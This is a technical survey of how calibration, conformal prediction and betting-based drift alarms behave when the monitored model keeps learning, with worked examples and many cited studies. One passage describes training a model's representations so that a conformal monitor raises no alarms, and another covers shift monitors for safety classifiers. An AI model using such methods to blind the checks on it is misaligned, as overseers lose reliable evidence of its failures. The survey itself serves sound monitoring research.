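A calibration reward can fail if the model almost never expresses doubt. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. In their analysis, reinforcement learning updates each possible confidence value in proportion to how often the model already states it, so training barely affects a value that the model states once in a thousand responses.

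In one experiment, training Qwen3-8B with RLCR reduced its calibration error but did not improve its AUROC. The model had shifted its confidence between a few high values until the average roughly matched its accuracy, without learning which answers were wrong. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Ma and colleagues trained the same model with RLCR and reported that the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.609 to 0.753, so the outcome seems to depend on details of the setup.

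The proposed remedy is supervised training before reinforcement learning, using examples that cover the whole range of confidence values. This improved calibration and ranking for five reinforcement-learning methods, in tests that included general reasoning as well as the maths used in training.

Similar problems arise when a model states its confidence before it starts reasoning. These early estimates would help in deciding how much computation to spend on a question, but *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that they were poorly calibrated in a model trained with reinforcement learning. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that, unless training began with a separate stage for early estimates, they collapsed to a few values and never recovered.

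These calibration rewards all require known correct answers during training, but Damani and colleagues also used a check that doesn't. If a question has only one correct answer, the confidences a model states for its different answers across repeated attempts should add up to at most 1. A model that gives one answer with 80% confidence and another with 70% must be overconfident about at least one of them. RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar tasks, and the totals for the model trained only on correctness were higher still. The check can't detect a model that has collapsed onto a single wrong answer, because one answer stated with 95% confidence gives a total of 0.95.

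## Does conformal calibration show drift or hide it?

Calibration rewards change the model, whereas conformal prediction only turns its scores into sets of answers. Coverage is the share of these sets that contain the correct answer, and conformal prediction guarantees a chosen coverage for any model, good or bad. That guarantee is attractive for a system that keeps learning, but it also means coverage can stay on target while the model fails.

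### Nine examples and a threshold

Suppose an engineer sets aside nine labelled examples that the model never trained on. Each example's score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so a high score means a bad prediction. In order, the scores are

0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80.

Split conformal prediction sets its threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of examples and α is the target miss rate. For α = 0.1, this is the ninth score, 0.80. The set for a new input then contains every answer with a score of at most 0.80, or a probability of at least 0.20. It contains two answers if the model's probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, but only one if they are 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01.

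The set misses the correct answer only if the new example's score is higher than all nine. If the ten examples are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so this happens at most one time in ten. In general,

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α.

The argument depends only on exchangeability. It holds even for a bad model, because the model's high scores raise the threshold and make the sets larger. If a new scanner makes a hospital's images harder to classify, a new image is more likely than the old ones to have the highest score, and coverage falls below 90%.

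The guarantee also holds only on average. Average coverage can meet its target while the prediction sets repeatedly miss a rare class, as Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*.

Prediction sets may barely grow when coverage falls, so an engineer who tracks set size without labels may notice little. In *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set a threshold for 90% coverage on ordinary photographs and then applied it to other collections. On new photographs gathered in the same way, coverage was 81% and the sets contained 2.5 answers on average. On photographs chosen because a similar network had misclassified them, coverage was 3%, but the average set grew only to 3.4 answers.

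### Stale scores

An update can break the guarantee even if the data stay the same, because the calibration scores come from the old model. Suppose an update doubles all the logits, as an entropy-lowering update might. The probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become 0.88, 0.11 and less than 0.01. The top answer is the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the second answer no longer reaches 0.20 and drops out of the set. Whenever the second answer is correct, the set now misses it.

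Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, measured this effect in five language models that they fine-tuned on one task after another. They kept each task's original threshold and retested the models on earlier tasks. In the most extreme case, coverage fell from 92% to 61% while accuracy stayed within three percentage points of its starting value. Across seven sequences of classification tasks, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 points and accuracy by 5.4. They also tried ten methods for preserving accuracy during fine-tuning, but most of the loss in coverage remained.

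In one of their most striking examples, a small model's coverage on a test of logical inference fell from 87% to 34% after it trained on an unrelated task, while its accuracy changed by two points. This example is weaker than it looks because the model's accuracy was 30% to begin with, on questions with three possible answers. The model was already guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

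To restore coverage, Shihab and colleagues hold 200 labelled examples per task out of all training. After every update, they rescore these examples with the new model and recalculate each task's threshold. The table compares this method with other remedies, using their largest Llama model on a mixed sequence of tasks.

| Recalibration after an update | Coverage lost, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 33.1 |
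| One threshold from the latest task's examples | 12.8 |
| Temperature scaling for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold from all tasks' examples | 5.6 |
| A separate threshold for each task | 1.8 |

Recalculating the scores requires the stored inputs and their labels, since the old scores are useless for a new model. The examples must also stay out of training, or the model will do better on them than on new data and the threshold will be too strict. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a method for deciding which actions a language-model classifier should block, calls for a fresh calibration set after every update. Fresh examples matter if the data have changed too, because stored ones can correct for changes in the model but not for new kinds of input or labels that are no longer right.

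*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (Cheng, Liang and Barber, 2026) describes a method that needs no separate calibration set. The method uses each new labelled example first for calibration with the current model, then for training. To decide whether a candidate answer belongs in a prediction set, it compares the candidate with every past example, each time using the model that existed when that example arrived. Both scores in each comparison therefore come from the same model, but the system has to keep all its old versions, or at least be able to run them.

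This weakens the coverage guarantee from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, so a 90% target guarantees only 80% coverage. Cheng and colleagues prove that no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions, although coverage in their linear regression experiment was very close to the target. Their main guarantee holds however the model changes, but it still requires exchangeable data.

### Adjusting the threshold after every miss

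Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the requirement of exchangeability. Their method replaces the fixed α in the threshold formula with a working error level αₜ, which changes after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the correct answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the level, which makes the next set larger, while a success raises the level slightly.

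With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. Suppose the model fails so badly that the correct answer always scores worse than every example in a fixed calibration set.

| Prediction | Result | Level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.100 |
| 1 to 11 | All missed | 0.001 |
| 12 | Missed | −0.008 |
| 13 to 20 | Sets contain every answer | 0.000 |
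| 21 | Missed | −0.009 |
| 22 to 30 | Sets contain every answer | 0.000 |

After twelve misses in a row, the level is below zero. No finite threshold achieves a negative error rate, so the set must contain every possible answer and can't miss. Once the level is back at zero, the threshold is again the highest calibration score, and the next set misses. This then repeats every ten predictions, with one miss and nine sets that contain everything. Coverage in each cycle is exactly 90%, even though the model is useless.

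Gibbs and Candès prove that coverage approaches its target on any sequence of data:

| misses/T − α | ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The bound holds because the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ: a negative level prevents misses, and a level above 1 produces empty sets, which always miss. The level after T predictions equals its starting value plus γ times the accumulated difference between the target and the misses, so that difference is also bounded. In the example, the miss rate can deviate from its target by at most 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 0.91 points after 10,000. The actual miss rate after 1,000 predictions would be 11%.

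This proof doesn't refer to the model's accuracy. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a "trivial predictor" that ignores the data and alternates between full and empty sets. With nine full sets for every empty one, it achieves 90% coverage. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) also notes that correct long-run coverage doesn't ensure reliable coverage at any particular time.

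### Coverage stays level while the sets grow

A dashboard that displays only coverage can look normal during severe drift. The drift shows up in the size of the prediction sets and in the working error level, which falls when the model starts to miss more often.

Kasa and colleagues tested five related methods on photographs whose distortions gradually grew stronger and then weaker. All five received the correct answer after each prediction. Four kept average coverage at 90%, but their sets averaged between 101 and 417 answers. A fixed threshold gave sets of about three answers, which included the correct answer for only 59% of the photographs.

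Large sets are harder to suppress when labels are available. If an update makes the model confident in wrong answers, the sets shrink at first and start to miss the correct label. Each miss lowers the level, so the sets grow again. The delay depends on γ. At the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, 0.005, the level falls from 0.1 to below zero after 23 misses in a row.

The level also moves when nothing has changed. Over a million predictions, the number of misses from perfectly calibrated sets with a 10% miss rate would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 300. But with γ = 0.01, adaptive conformal inference keeps the total within 91 of its target. It can do this only by adjusting the level to offset chance variation, which makes coverage fluctuate from one moment to the next. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that any method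 with such strict control has a drawback of this kind on stable data. Small movements in the level are therefore to be expected, and an unusually steady coverage record isn't evidence of a stable model.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the price volatility of 12 shares and reported good coverage for all of them, measured over periods of about two years. For one company, a fixed level failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive level kept coverage near 90%. Their later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives guarantees over shorter periods, even when the size of the shift is unknown.

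Adaptive conformal inference needs the correct answer after every prediction. Volatility is a convenient case because that answer arrives every day, but an engineer with all the answers can calculate the error rate directly. For the card-fraud company, missed fraud wouldn't lower the level until customers reported it weeks later.

Using the model's top answer in place of the missing label would make matters worse. The set almost always contains that answer, so the level would keep rising and the sets would keep shrinking until they left out the top answer 10% of the time. The long-run bound would still hold, but it would apply to how often the sets contain the model's answer instead of the correct one.

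### An indicator for models that adapt without labels

Several methods try to correct the threshold using only unlabelled data from the new environment. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) propose one called QTC in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*. QTC estimates the correction from how the model's scores have shifted. They acknowledge that correcting the threshold without labels cannot guarantee coverage in general.

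Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Uncertainty Indicator for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, argue that QTC is unreliable for an adapting model because it trusts that model's scores. Their indicator also uses the original model. It keeps a small set of labelled images from the original data and handles each incoming batch in four steps:

1. Run both the original and the current model on the labelled images and on the batch, and combine their outputs for each image.
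2. Measure how much the combined outputs for the batch differ from those for the labelled images.
3. Score the labelled images with the current model to get the usual threshold, then loosen it by a multiple β of that difference.
4. Use the loosened threshold to build a set for each image in the batch.

The published formula subtracts the correction, which would make the sets smaller, but the accompanying explanation and the results both imply that the correction makes them larger. The table shows one comparison with a coverage target of 90%.

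| Method | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold | 37% | 0.5 |
| QTC | 56% | 1.1 |
| Conformal indicator | 86% | 9.3 |
| Conformal indicator that also guides adaptation | 89% | 11.5 |

With the ordinary threshold, the sets contained the correct label for only 37% of the images, although the model's top answer was correct for 65%. About half or more of the sets were empty. This is likely because the adapted model was much more confident on the clean labelled images than on the distorted ones, so the threshold from the clean images was too strict.

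The indicator's sets also determine how much the model learns from each image. An image whose set contains one answer gets a weight of 1, and the weight falls to almost zero for the largest set in the batch. If the largest set has 11 answers, an image with three gets a weight of 0.8. Images with empty sets get no weight. This weighting lowered the error rate from 35.2% to 32.7% in the comparison above, and from 62% to 46% when Lyu and colleagues combined it with Tent on images from 100 classes. But an image that the model misclassifies with high confidence can also have a one-answer set, so the model would learn the wrong answer at full weight.

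Set size was not a reliable guide to the error rate either. In one test on the 100-class images, RDumb had a 45% error rate and sets averaging 2.2 answers, while another adaptation method had a 29% error rate and sets averaging 5.8. Coverage was about 88% for both. Coverage also depends on β. Lyu and colleagues found that a low value corrects too little and a high one too much. Without labels from the new data, an engineer can't tell which has happened.

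### Widening the sets with entropy

Kasa and colleagues use the model's own entropy to decide how much to enlarge the sets. For a coverage target of 90%, they compute u, the 90th percentile of entropy across the new predictions. They then multiply every probability by u, or by 1 if u is less than 1, before comparing it with the threshold. With a threshold of 0.20 and u = 2, an answer needs a probability of 0.10 to enter the set. A stronger version squares the multiplier, which lowers the requirement to 0.05.

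If an update reduces u from 2 to 0.5, the multiplier becomes 1 and the correction disappears, whether or not the model has improved. The method can't help a two-class classifier, because its entropy never exceeds 0.69.

Kasa and colleagues combine this correction with entropy minimisation because they expect it to improve the model and shrink very large sets. Their results with Tent can be used to test whether suppressing entropy also keeps the sets small. The table uses the stronger version, again with a 90% coverage target.

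| Images | Frozen model: coverage | Set size | With Tent: coverage | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs similar to the originals | 91% | 8.0 | 92% | 9.6 |
| Paintings, sculptures and drawings | 73% | 23 | 77% | 17 |
| Photographs chosen as difficult | 58% | 204 | 40% | 24 |
| Wildlife photographs | 89% | 5.7 | 85% | 3.4 |
| Human cells | 90% | 137 | 92% | 176 |
| Satellite images | 96% | 15.6 | 94% | 13.4 |

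Coverage rose on three datasets and fell on three. The difficult photographs show the clearest suppression. Without the entropy correction, Tent raised coverage on them from 7% to 21%, so the model's own scores became more useful. With the correction, coverage fell by 18 points because the prediction sets shrank by almost nine tenths. This case needs some caution, since the frozen model's coverage on the same dataset was only 27% in another comparison, where a different adaptation method raised it to 30%.

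On the gradually changing distortions, entropy minimisation raised average coverage from 84% to 88% and shrank the sets from 37 answers to 22. But over the worst stretch of 128 images, coverage was still 20 points off target, compared with 5 to 7 points for the four methods that used labels and reached the target on average.

None of these tests covers a collapsing model, for which the problem should be most severe. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that Tent tripled the calibration error on images with one unchanging kind of noise, and that calibration kept worsening as adaptation continued. Under such conditions, a correction based on entropy would shrink just when a larger one was needed. The correction is safer with a frozen model, as in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025).

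### What the bounds require

Mathematical bounds can limit the loss of coverage when the data are not exchangeable. Shihab and colleagues derive one that separates changes in the model from changes in the data:

loss of coverage ≤ M · L · (distance between old and new weights) + TV.

L is the most a score can change per unit of movement in the weights, M is the highest density of the scores near the threshold, and TV is the total variation distance between the old and new data. An engineer can measure how far the weights have moved, but L is hard to establish for a large network.

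The last term is a greater obstacle because it covers inputs and correct answers together. In the earlier hospital example, new guidelines raised the share of low-reading patients who needed treatment from 5% to 50%. These patients made up 80% of all patients, so the distance is 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36, and coverage could fall from 90% to as low as 54%. The inputs didn't change, so an estimate of the distance based on them alone would be zero.

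Other bounds have similar requirements. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage using the distance between the old and new distributions of scores, but calculating the new scores requires labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) calibrates on labels the model guesses for the new data. Its guarantee requires a limit on how much the inputs within each class have shifted. In experiments, the method reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger prediction sets.

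Han and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is needed for the sets to cover every class without being needlessly large. They construct two situations with the same labelled old data and the same new inputs, but different correct answers for some of those inputs. No method can distinguish the two without new labels, however many unlabelled examples the engineer collects. Sets large enough for one situation are therefore larger than necessary in the other.

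Their alternative is to label a sample of the new data. For 90% coverage of every class with 95% confidence, their procedure needs at least 57 labelled examples per class when there are ten classes, and 101 when there are 1,000. If a class has fewer, the procedure includes it in every prediction set.

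## Do alarms with false-alarm guarantees work when the monitored model is learning?

Statisticians can also use conformal prediction's ranking of scores to test whether the data have changed. If the scores are exchangeable, the engineer can cap the chance that the alarm ever goes off at a chosen limit, such as 5%. A model that keeps learning changes its own scores, which can break this guarantee and can also stop the alarm from detecting real drift.

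Ordinary tests don't guarantee a limit on false alarms when they are repeated, because every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) showed this with a standard confidence bound in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. The error rate stayed near the intended 10% when they calculated the bound once, but soon exceeded 10% when they recalculated the bound as new data arrived.

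### How a betting test works

Imagine a gambler who bets that the data have changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of one and cannot borrow. Each new score gets a conformal p-value:

p = (number of earlier scores above the new one + u) / (number of earlier scores + 1).

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1. If the scores are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier p-values were. An unusually high score has a p-value near zero.

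Before each score arrives, the gambler chooses a stake ε between −2 and 2, using only past p-values. The new p-value then multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + ε(p − 0.5).

With a negative stake, the gambler wins when p is below 0.5. If nothing has changed, p averages 0.5 and the multiplier averages 1, so no strategy makes money on average.

Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm. In a fair game that starts with wealth of 1, the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. If this happened 6% of the time, average wealth would be at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2, but a fair game keeps the average at 1. The chance of reaching 20 is therefore at most 1/20, or 5%.

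The table continues the earlier example of nine calibration scores between 0.02 and 0.80. The first two new scores are ordinary, and the rest come after a shift. For simplicity, u is fixed at 0.5 and the stake at −2, so the multiplier is 2 − 2p.

| New score | p-value | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.5/10 = 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 2.5/11 = 0.23 | 1.55 | 1.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.5/12 = 0.04 | 1.92 | 2.07 |
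| 0.95 | 0.5/13 = 0.04 | 1.92 | 3.99 |
| 0.85 | 2.5/14 = 0.18 | 1.64 | 6.55 |
| 0.92 | 1.5/15 = 0.10 | 1.80 | 11.8 |
| 0.88 | 3.5/16 = 0.22 | 1.56 | 18.4 |
| 0.94 | 1.5/17 = 0.09 | 1.82 | 33.6 |

The alarm goes off at the last score. Statisticians call this kind of test a conformal test martingale, where "martingale" is the mathematical term for wealth in a fair game. The score can be the model's entropy or its error.

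### When shifted scores become normal

In the table, 0.88 is higher than all nine original scores, but its p-value is 0.22 because three of the earlier shifted scores are higher. Each shifted score joins the pool that later scores are compared with. If every new score lies above the original nine, the average p-value is 0.05 at first, 0.26 after nine shifted scores and 0.45 after 81. By then the gambler can win almost nothing more. An early shift is especially easy to miss because the pool contains few ordinary scores at that point.

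Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with two classes of data, one of which made up 25% of the training examples. When that class made up 75% of the data from the first day of deployment, the test's wealth did not grow, because all the scores the test received were alike. When 100 ordinary examples came first, the test detected the shift in only a small fraction of 50 runs, although the shift lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points. They also warn that wealth can start to fall again as the shifted data become the norm.

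One remedy is to compare every new score with a fixed set of old ones, which would have set off the alarm in the table one score earlier. But a fixed set can be unrepresentative by chance, and this biases every later p-value in the same way. With 500 reference scores, the p-values of ordinary scores can easily average 0.48 instead of 0.50. A gambler with a well-chosen stake could turn that bias into a false alarm after roughly 1,250 predictions.

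*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind for safety classifiers, which uses scores from 500 harmless inputs as its reference set. The paper acknowledges that the false-alarm guarantee is unproven when the same reference set is used repeatedly, and it checks the false-alarm rate only by experiment.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, explain a correction that Shaer and colleagues published the same year. It charges the gambler a tax on every bet. If r is the share of reference scores at or below the new one, and η is a stake between −1 and 1, the multiplier is

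1 + κ(η(r − 0.5) − |η|w).

The tax rate w is a likely upper limit on how far the reference set differs from the true distribution, and κ is a scaling constant. A simple choice for n reference scores is w = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the chance that the difference exceeds w.

Because of w, small reference sets are nearly useless. With δ = 0.05 and nine reference scores, w is 0.45. Even if every new score is higher than all nine, the alarm needs 62 new scores to go off, compared with five if there are 1,000 reference scores. With 1,000, w is still 0.043, so the test cannot reliably detect a shift that moves the average of r by less than 4.3 percentage points. The limit on false alarms also rises from 5% to 9.75%, because the reference set itself may be unrepresentative.

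The method is also slower to detect late shifts. Before a shift, the gambler loses money to the tax on every bet and must win it back afterwards. Liu and colleagues found that the median detection delay grew roughly ninefold when a shift came after 4,000 ordinary scores. Their own version divides the initial wealth among many gamblers who start betting at different times, so the one who starts just after the shift has no losses to win back. When shifts came after 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary scores, this version detected them two to five times faster than earlier tests. They also prove that for any method with a lifetime limit on false alarms, the delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the shift.

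*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids the penalty by calculating exactly how the ranks depend on one another. Nine reference scores leave ten gaps where a new score can fall, each equally likely at first. If five new scores have all landed in the top gap, the sixth has a 6/15, or 40%, chance of landing there too, even when nothing has changed. This is because the reference scores may have been low by chance. The gambler bets against these exact probabilities.

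Researchers have studied detection less than false alarms. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) notes that there is still limited systematic analysis of how often and how quickly conformal martingales detect shifts.

### Harmless changes also set off the alarm

A betting test detects changes in the scores, whether or not they are harmful. If a model suddenly became more accurate, its errors would have high p-values, and a positive stake would greatly increase the gambler's wealth.

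Podkopaev and Ramdas compared harmful and harmless drift using a score that reflected how highly the model ranked the correct answer. In the harmless case, one class grew slowly from 10% to 45% of the data, which barely affected the error rate. In the harmful case, it grew at the same pace from 50% to 85%. The gambler's wealth behaved similarly in both cases. The test consistently detected only a sharper drift, from 10% to 90% in large steps. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend testing the error rate instead.

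In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) keep the betting test but try to stop it from raising alarms over mild changes in the inputs. Their example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An influx of young adults would be harmless, because the training data covers such patients well and their risk is easier to predict. Harmful changes would include the arrival of patients much older than those in the training data, or of a new microbe that causes severe illness in children.

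WATCH runs one betting test on the inputs alone and another on the model's errors. When the first detects a change, WATCH estimates how common each kind of patient has become and weights the reference patients' errors to match the new mix. Suppose half the reference patients are young, and every young patient's error is smaller than every old patient's. If 80% of new patients are young, the average p-value without weights rises from 0.50 to about 0.65, and the bets on the errors can profit from this. Weighting young patients to count for 80% of the reference returns the average to 0.50.

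If the patients are older than anyone in the reference data, weighting can't correct for the difference, and the error test raises an alarm. If the error test raises an alarm but the input test does not, WATCH attributes the alarm to a changed relation between inputs and answers. WATCH responded as intended in simulations of these three cases. The error test needs the correct answers, though, and WATCH adapts only the comparison, keeping the model frozen until an alarm indicates that it needs retraining. The simulations therefore don't show what happens when the model learns between alarms.

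### Forecasts that share their answers

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tested a betting alarm on a model that learned from the errors the alarm monitored. They used three frozen forecasting models, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, on five public data streams: two of transformer oil temperatures, and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic. At each time step, the forecaster predicted the next 96 values.

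A Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates as measurements arrive, then corrects the forecast by learning a scale and an offset for each of the 96 positions. The monitoring score is the sum of the squared errors, each divided by the filter's predicted variance. When the gambler's wealth reaches 20, the filter becomes more responsive for 50 steps.

On data without artificial corruption, the alarm went off in every run. These alarms may have been correct, since real weather and traffic change. The alarm also had no formal guarantee, because it compared each score with only the previous 250 and restarted after going off. Han and colleagues therefore replayed saved scores through the standard test, which keeps all earlier scores and never restarts. Its wealth reached 20 in all 180 replays, when at most nine would be expected from exchangeable scores.

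One cause is that forecasts share their answers. With hourly data, a forecast made at noon covers 96 hours, and the next one covers 95 of the same hours. A single strange hour therefore raises up to 96 scores in a row. If the noise in each hour is independent, the correlation between scores k steps apart is

(96 − k)/96,

which is 0.99 for neighbours and 0.5 for scores 48 steps apart. High scores tend to follow high scores, so their order carries information and they are not exchangeable.

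To isolate this effect, Han and colleagues simulated data in which nothing changed. In one version each forecast had independent noise, and in the other the answers overlapped as they do in practice. Each version had 60 runs of 20,000 steps. The table shows how many raised a false alarm in the standard test, where the guarantee allows at most three on average. The ranges come from repeating the test with different random numbers for u.

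| Source of the scores | Independent answers | Overlapping answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scorer that knows the true noise | 2 or 3 of 60 | 58 or 59 of 60 |
| Learning filter | 1 or 2 of 60 | 54 or 55 of 60 |

Overlap broke the guarantee even without learning. Testing only every 96th score removes the overlap and restores the guarantee for the fixed scorer. It also made false alarms rare for the learning filter, but no proof covers that case because the filter's corrections still depend on all the earlier answers. On the real streams, 3% to 4% of these thinned sequences led to an alarm, compared with 63% to 67% of equally long runs of consecutive scores.

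The standard test also raised alarms on the frozen forecasters' errors, in all 45 runs with one way of scaling the errors and in 39 with another. So the alarms on real data did not require the filter to be learning.

Learning can still cause false alarms. In another simulation, the underlying parameters were fixed, but the filter gradually learned how noisy the data were. As its noise estimate improved, the average score rose from about 90 to 96. Because each new score was higher than most of the earlier ones, the test flagged the improvement as drift. Every version that learned the noise level during monitoring, with the usual short warm-up and starting values, raised an alarm in all 60 runs, while versions with a fixed noise level did so in one to three. A longer warm-up before monitoring eliminated these alarms.

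### A change the learner absorbs

Learning can also hide real changes. Han and colleagues added a lasting change to each stream, then ran a related detector that keeps starting new bets on the errors of the frozen forecaster and, separately, on those of the learning filter. Within 960 steps, the detector raised an alarm on the frozen forecaster's errors in 28 of 45 runs and on the filter's errors in none. Without the added change, it raised no alarms on the frozen forecaster's errors.

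The filter adapted to the change within about 96 steps, after which its errors were no longer unusual. The frozen forecaster's error scores were still 14 to 17 times their normal level at step 2,000.

An alarm on the filter's errors may not be needed if the filter has adapted to the change. With realistic feedback, the filter's error after a change was 16% to 73% of the frozen forecaster's on four of the streams, but 2 to 323 times as large on the weather stream. The filter's errors raised no alarm on any stream, so the lack of an alarm was not evidence that the filter had adapted. An alarm on the frozen forecaster's errors shows that the world has changed, but not whether the corrected forecasts are still good.

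### When the response does the damage

The automatic responses to unnecessary alarms sometimes ruined the forecasts. After each alarm, the system quadrupled the filter's uncertainty about its own corrections, which Han and colleagues call a soft reset. This makes the filter give more weight to new data, which is dangerous if those data are strange. Unlike the resets in SAR and ASR, a soft reset does not restore the original model.

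The weather stream contains a disturbance that lasts three time steps. When the filter received its answers immediately, the full response drove the average error of two of the three forecasters above 100 times that of a simple seasonal forecast in every run. Han and colleagues stopped runs at that threshold. The third forecaster's final error was 2.6 to 3.1 with the full response, compared with 0.36 when the filter ran without an alarm.

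The soft reset alone reproduced the explosions. Removing it but keeping the rest of the response reduced failures from 60 to 1 out of 450 runs, across all streams and several kinds of artificial corruption. These runs used immediate feedback, which is unrealistic because the next 96 values are unknown when the forecast is made. With feedback delayed by 96 steps, only two runs failed with the soft reset and three without it, but removing it still lowered the final error on the weather stream in all 20 repeats for every forecaster.

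The study covers only one main learning method, five fixed data streams and one forecast length. Most settings had three repeats on identical data, which give little evidence of how results would vary on new streams. The filter was also a weak learner. With realistic feedback, it did worse than the uncorrected forecaster in 29 of 30 comparisons. But the filter's weakness doesn't explain the broken guarantee on its own, because another method, ORCA, improved the forecasts on every stream except weather and its errors still triggered the standard test in all 45 runs. The evidence on absorbed changes is weaker, since it comes from an exploratory follow-up that used only the filter.

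The overlap problem also arises only in multi-step forecasts. A classifier that labels separate images does not reuse its answers, although updating it can still change its scores.

### Using the bet to guide adaptation

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) uses a betting test to decide how an image classifier should adapt. The method records the original model's entropies on familiar, unlabelled images. For each new image, it calculates u, the share of those entropies that are no higher than the current model's entropy. If nothing has changed, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gambler bets against this even spread.

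The gambler's stake ε then sets a target for the model. Instead of pushing entropy towards zero, as Tent does, the method moves it from position u in the familiar distribution towards position

½εu² + (1 − ½ε)u.

Suppose a new image has higher entropy than 90% of familiar images, so u = 0.9. If the stake ε is 1, the target is slightly lower, at the entropy that is higher than 85.5% of familiar images. The target is the current entropy if ε is 0, so the model doesn't change. A stake near zero therefore protects a model that needs no adaptation. On ordinary photographs the stake stayed near zero, and the method changed the weights and calibration much less than entropy minimisation did.

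The method also worked well on many distorted photographs. A vision transformer's average accuracy rose from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 64.1% for the best competing method. Results were less even for a second network, ResNet50. The method lowered its accuracy on four distortions, which are included in the table.

| Distortion | No adaptation | Entropy matching |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 40.3% | 21.6% |
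| Elastic distortion | 18.6% | 9.1% |
| Frost | 47.0% | 42.7% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 19.8% | 18.9% |
| Average of all 15 | 31.4% | 38.9% |

On slightly brightened photographs, the gambler's wealth reached about 10²⁰⁰ when the model didn't adapt, so the test is very sensitive. When the model adapted, wealth grew more slowly and then levelled off. Bar and colleagues take this as a sign of success, because the model's entropies had become statistically indistinguishable from familiar ones. But the updates train the model to produce familiar entropies whether or not its answers are right, so the plateau isn't evidence that accuracy has recovered. Bar and colleagues don't report the gambler's wealth under snow, where accuracy nearly halved.

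An early alarm would still be useful, since wealth can pass 20 long before it levels off. A test that restarted after adaptation would be much less informative. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a change in class frequencies could trigger unnecessary adaptation. If a camera starts to photograph more of a class that is hard for the model to classify, average entropy rises even though the images of each class still look the same. The method would then adapt the model to reduce uncertainty that was justified.

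*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) trains a model's internal representations so that a conformal martingale detects no shift in them. The aim is to learn features that stay useful in new environments. A monitor that used those representations would raise no alarms by design, so the absence of alarms would not be independent evidence that the model still worked.

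## What has to stay fixed for the alarm to keep working?

An update can change a model's answers and its uncertainty, but not which answers are correct. An alarm that compares predictions with labels therefore keeps measuring the same thing however the model learns. Without labels, engineers need something else that updates don't change, such as stored examples, a frozen copy of the model or a second model.

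### Tracking the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their test for systems that receive at least some labels, immediately or after a delay. It compares two limits. U is an upper limit on the model's original error rate, which engineers calculate once from labelled data. Lₜ is a lower limit on its average error rate since deployment, which the test recalculates as labels arrive. The alarm goes off when

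Lₜ > U + tolerance.

The margin in Lₜ is wide enough to hold at all times simultaneously, so frequent checks don't add false alarms. If U has a 2.5% chance of being too low and Lₜ a 17.5% chance of ever being too high, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 20%. The data can drift in any way, as long as the examples are independent of one another.

This protection makes the test slow. Suppose a model gets 10% of 1,000 labelled examples wrong. A standard margin for a 2.5% risk is 4.3 percentage points, so U is 14.3%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm sounds only when Lₜ passes 19.3%, so a model whose error rate settles at 18% will probably never trigger it.

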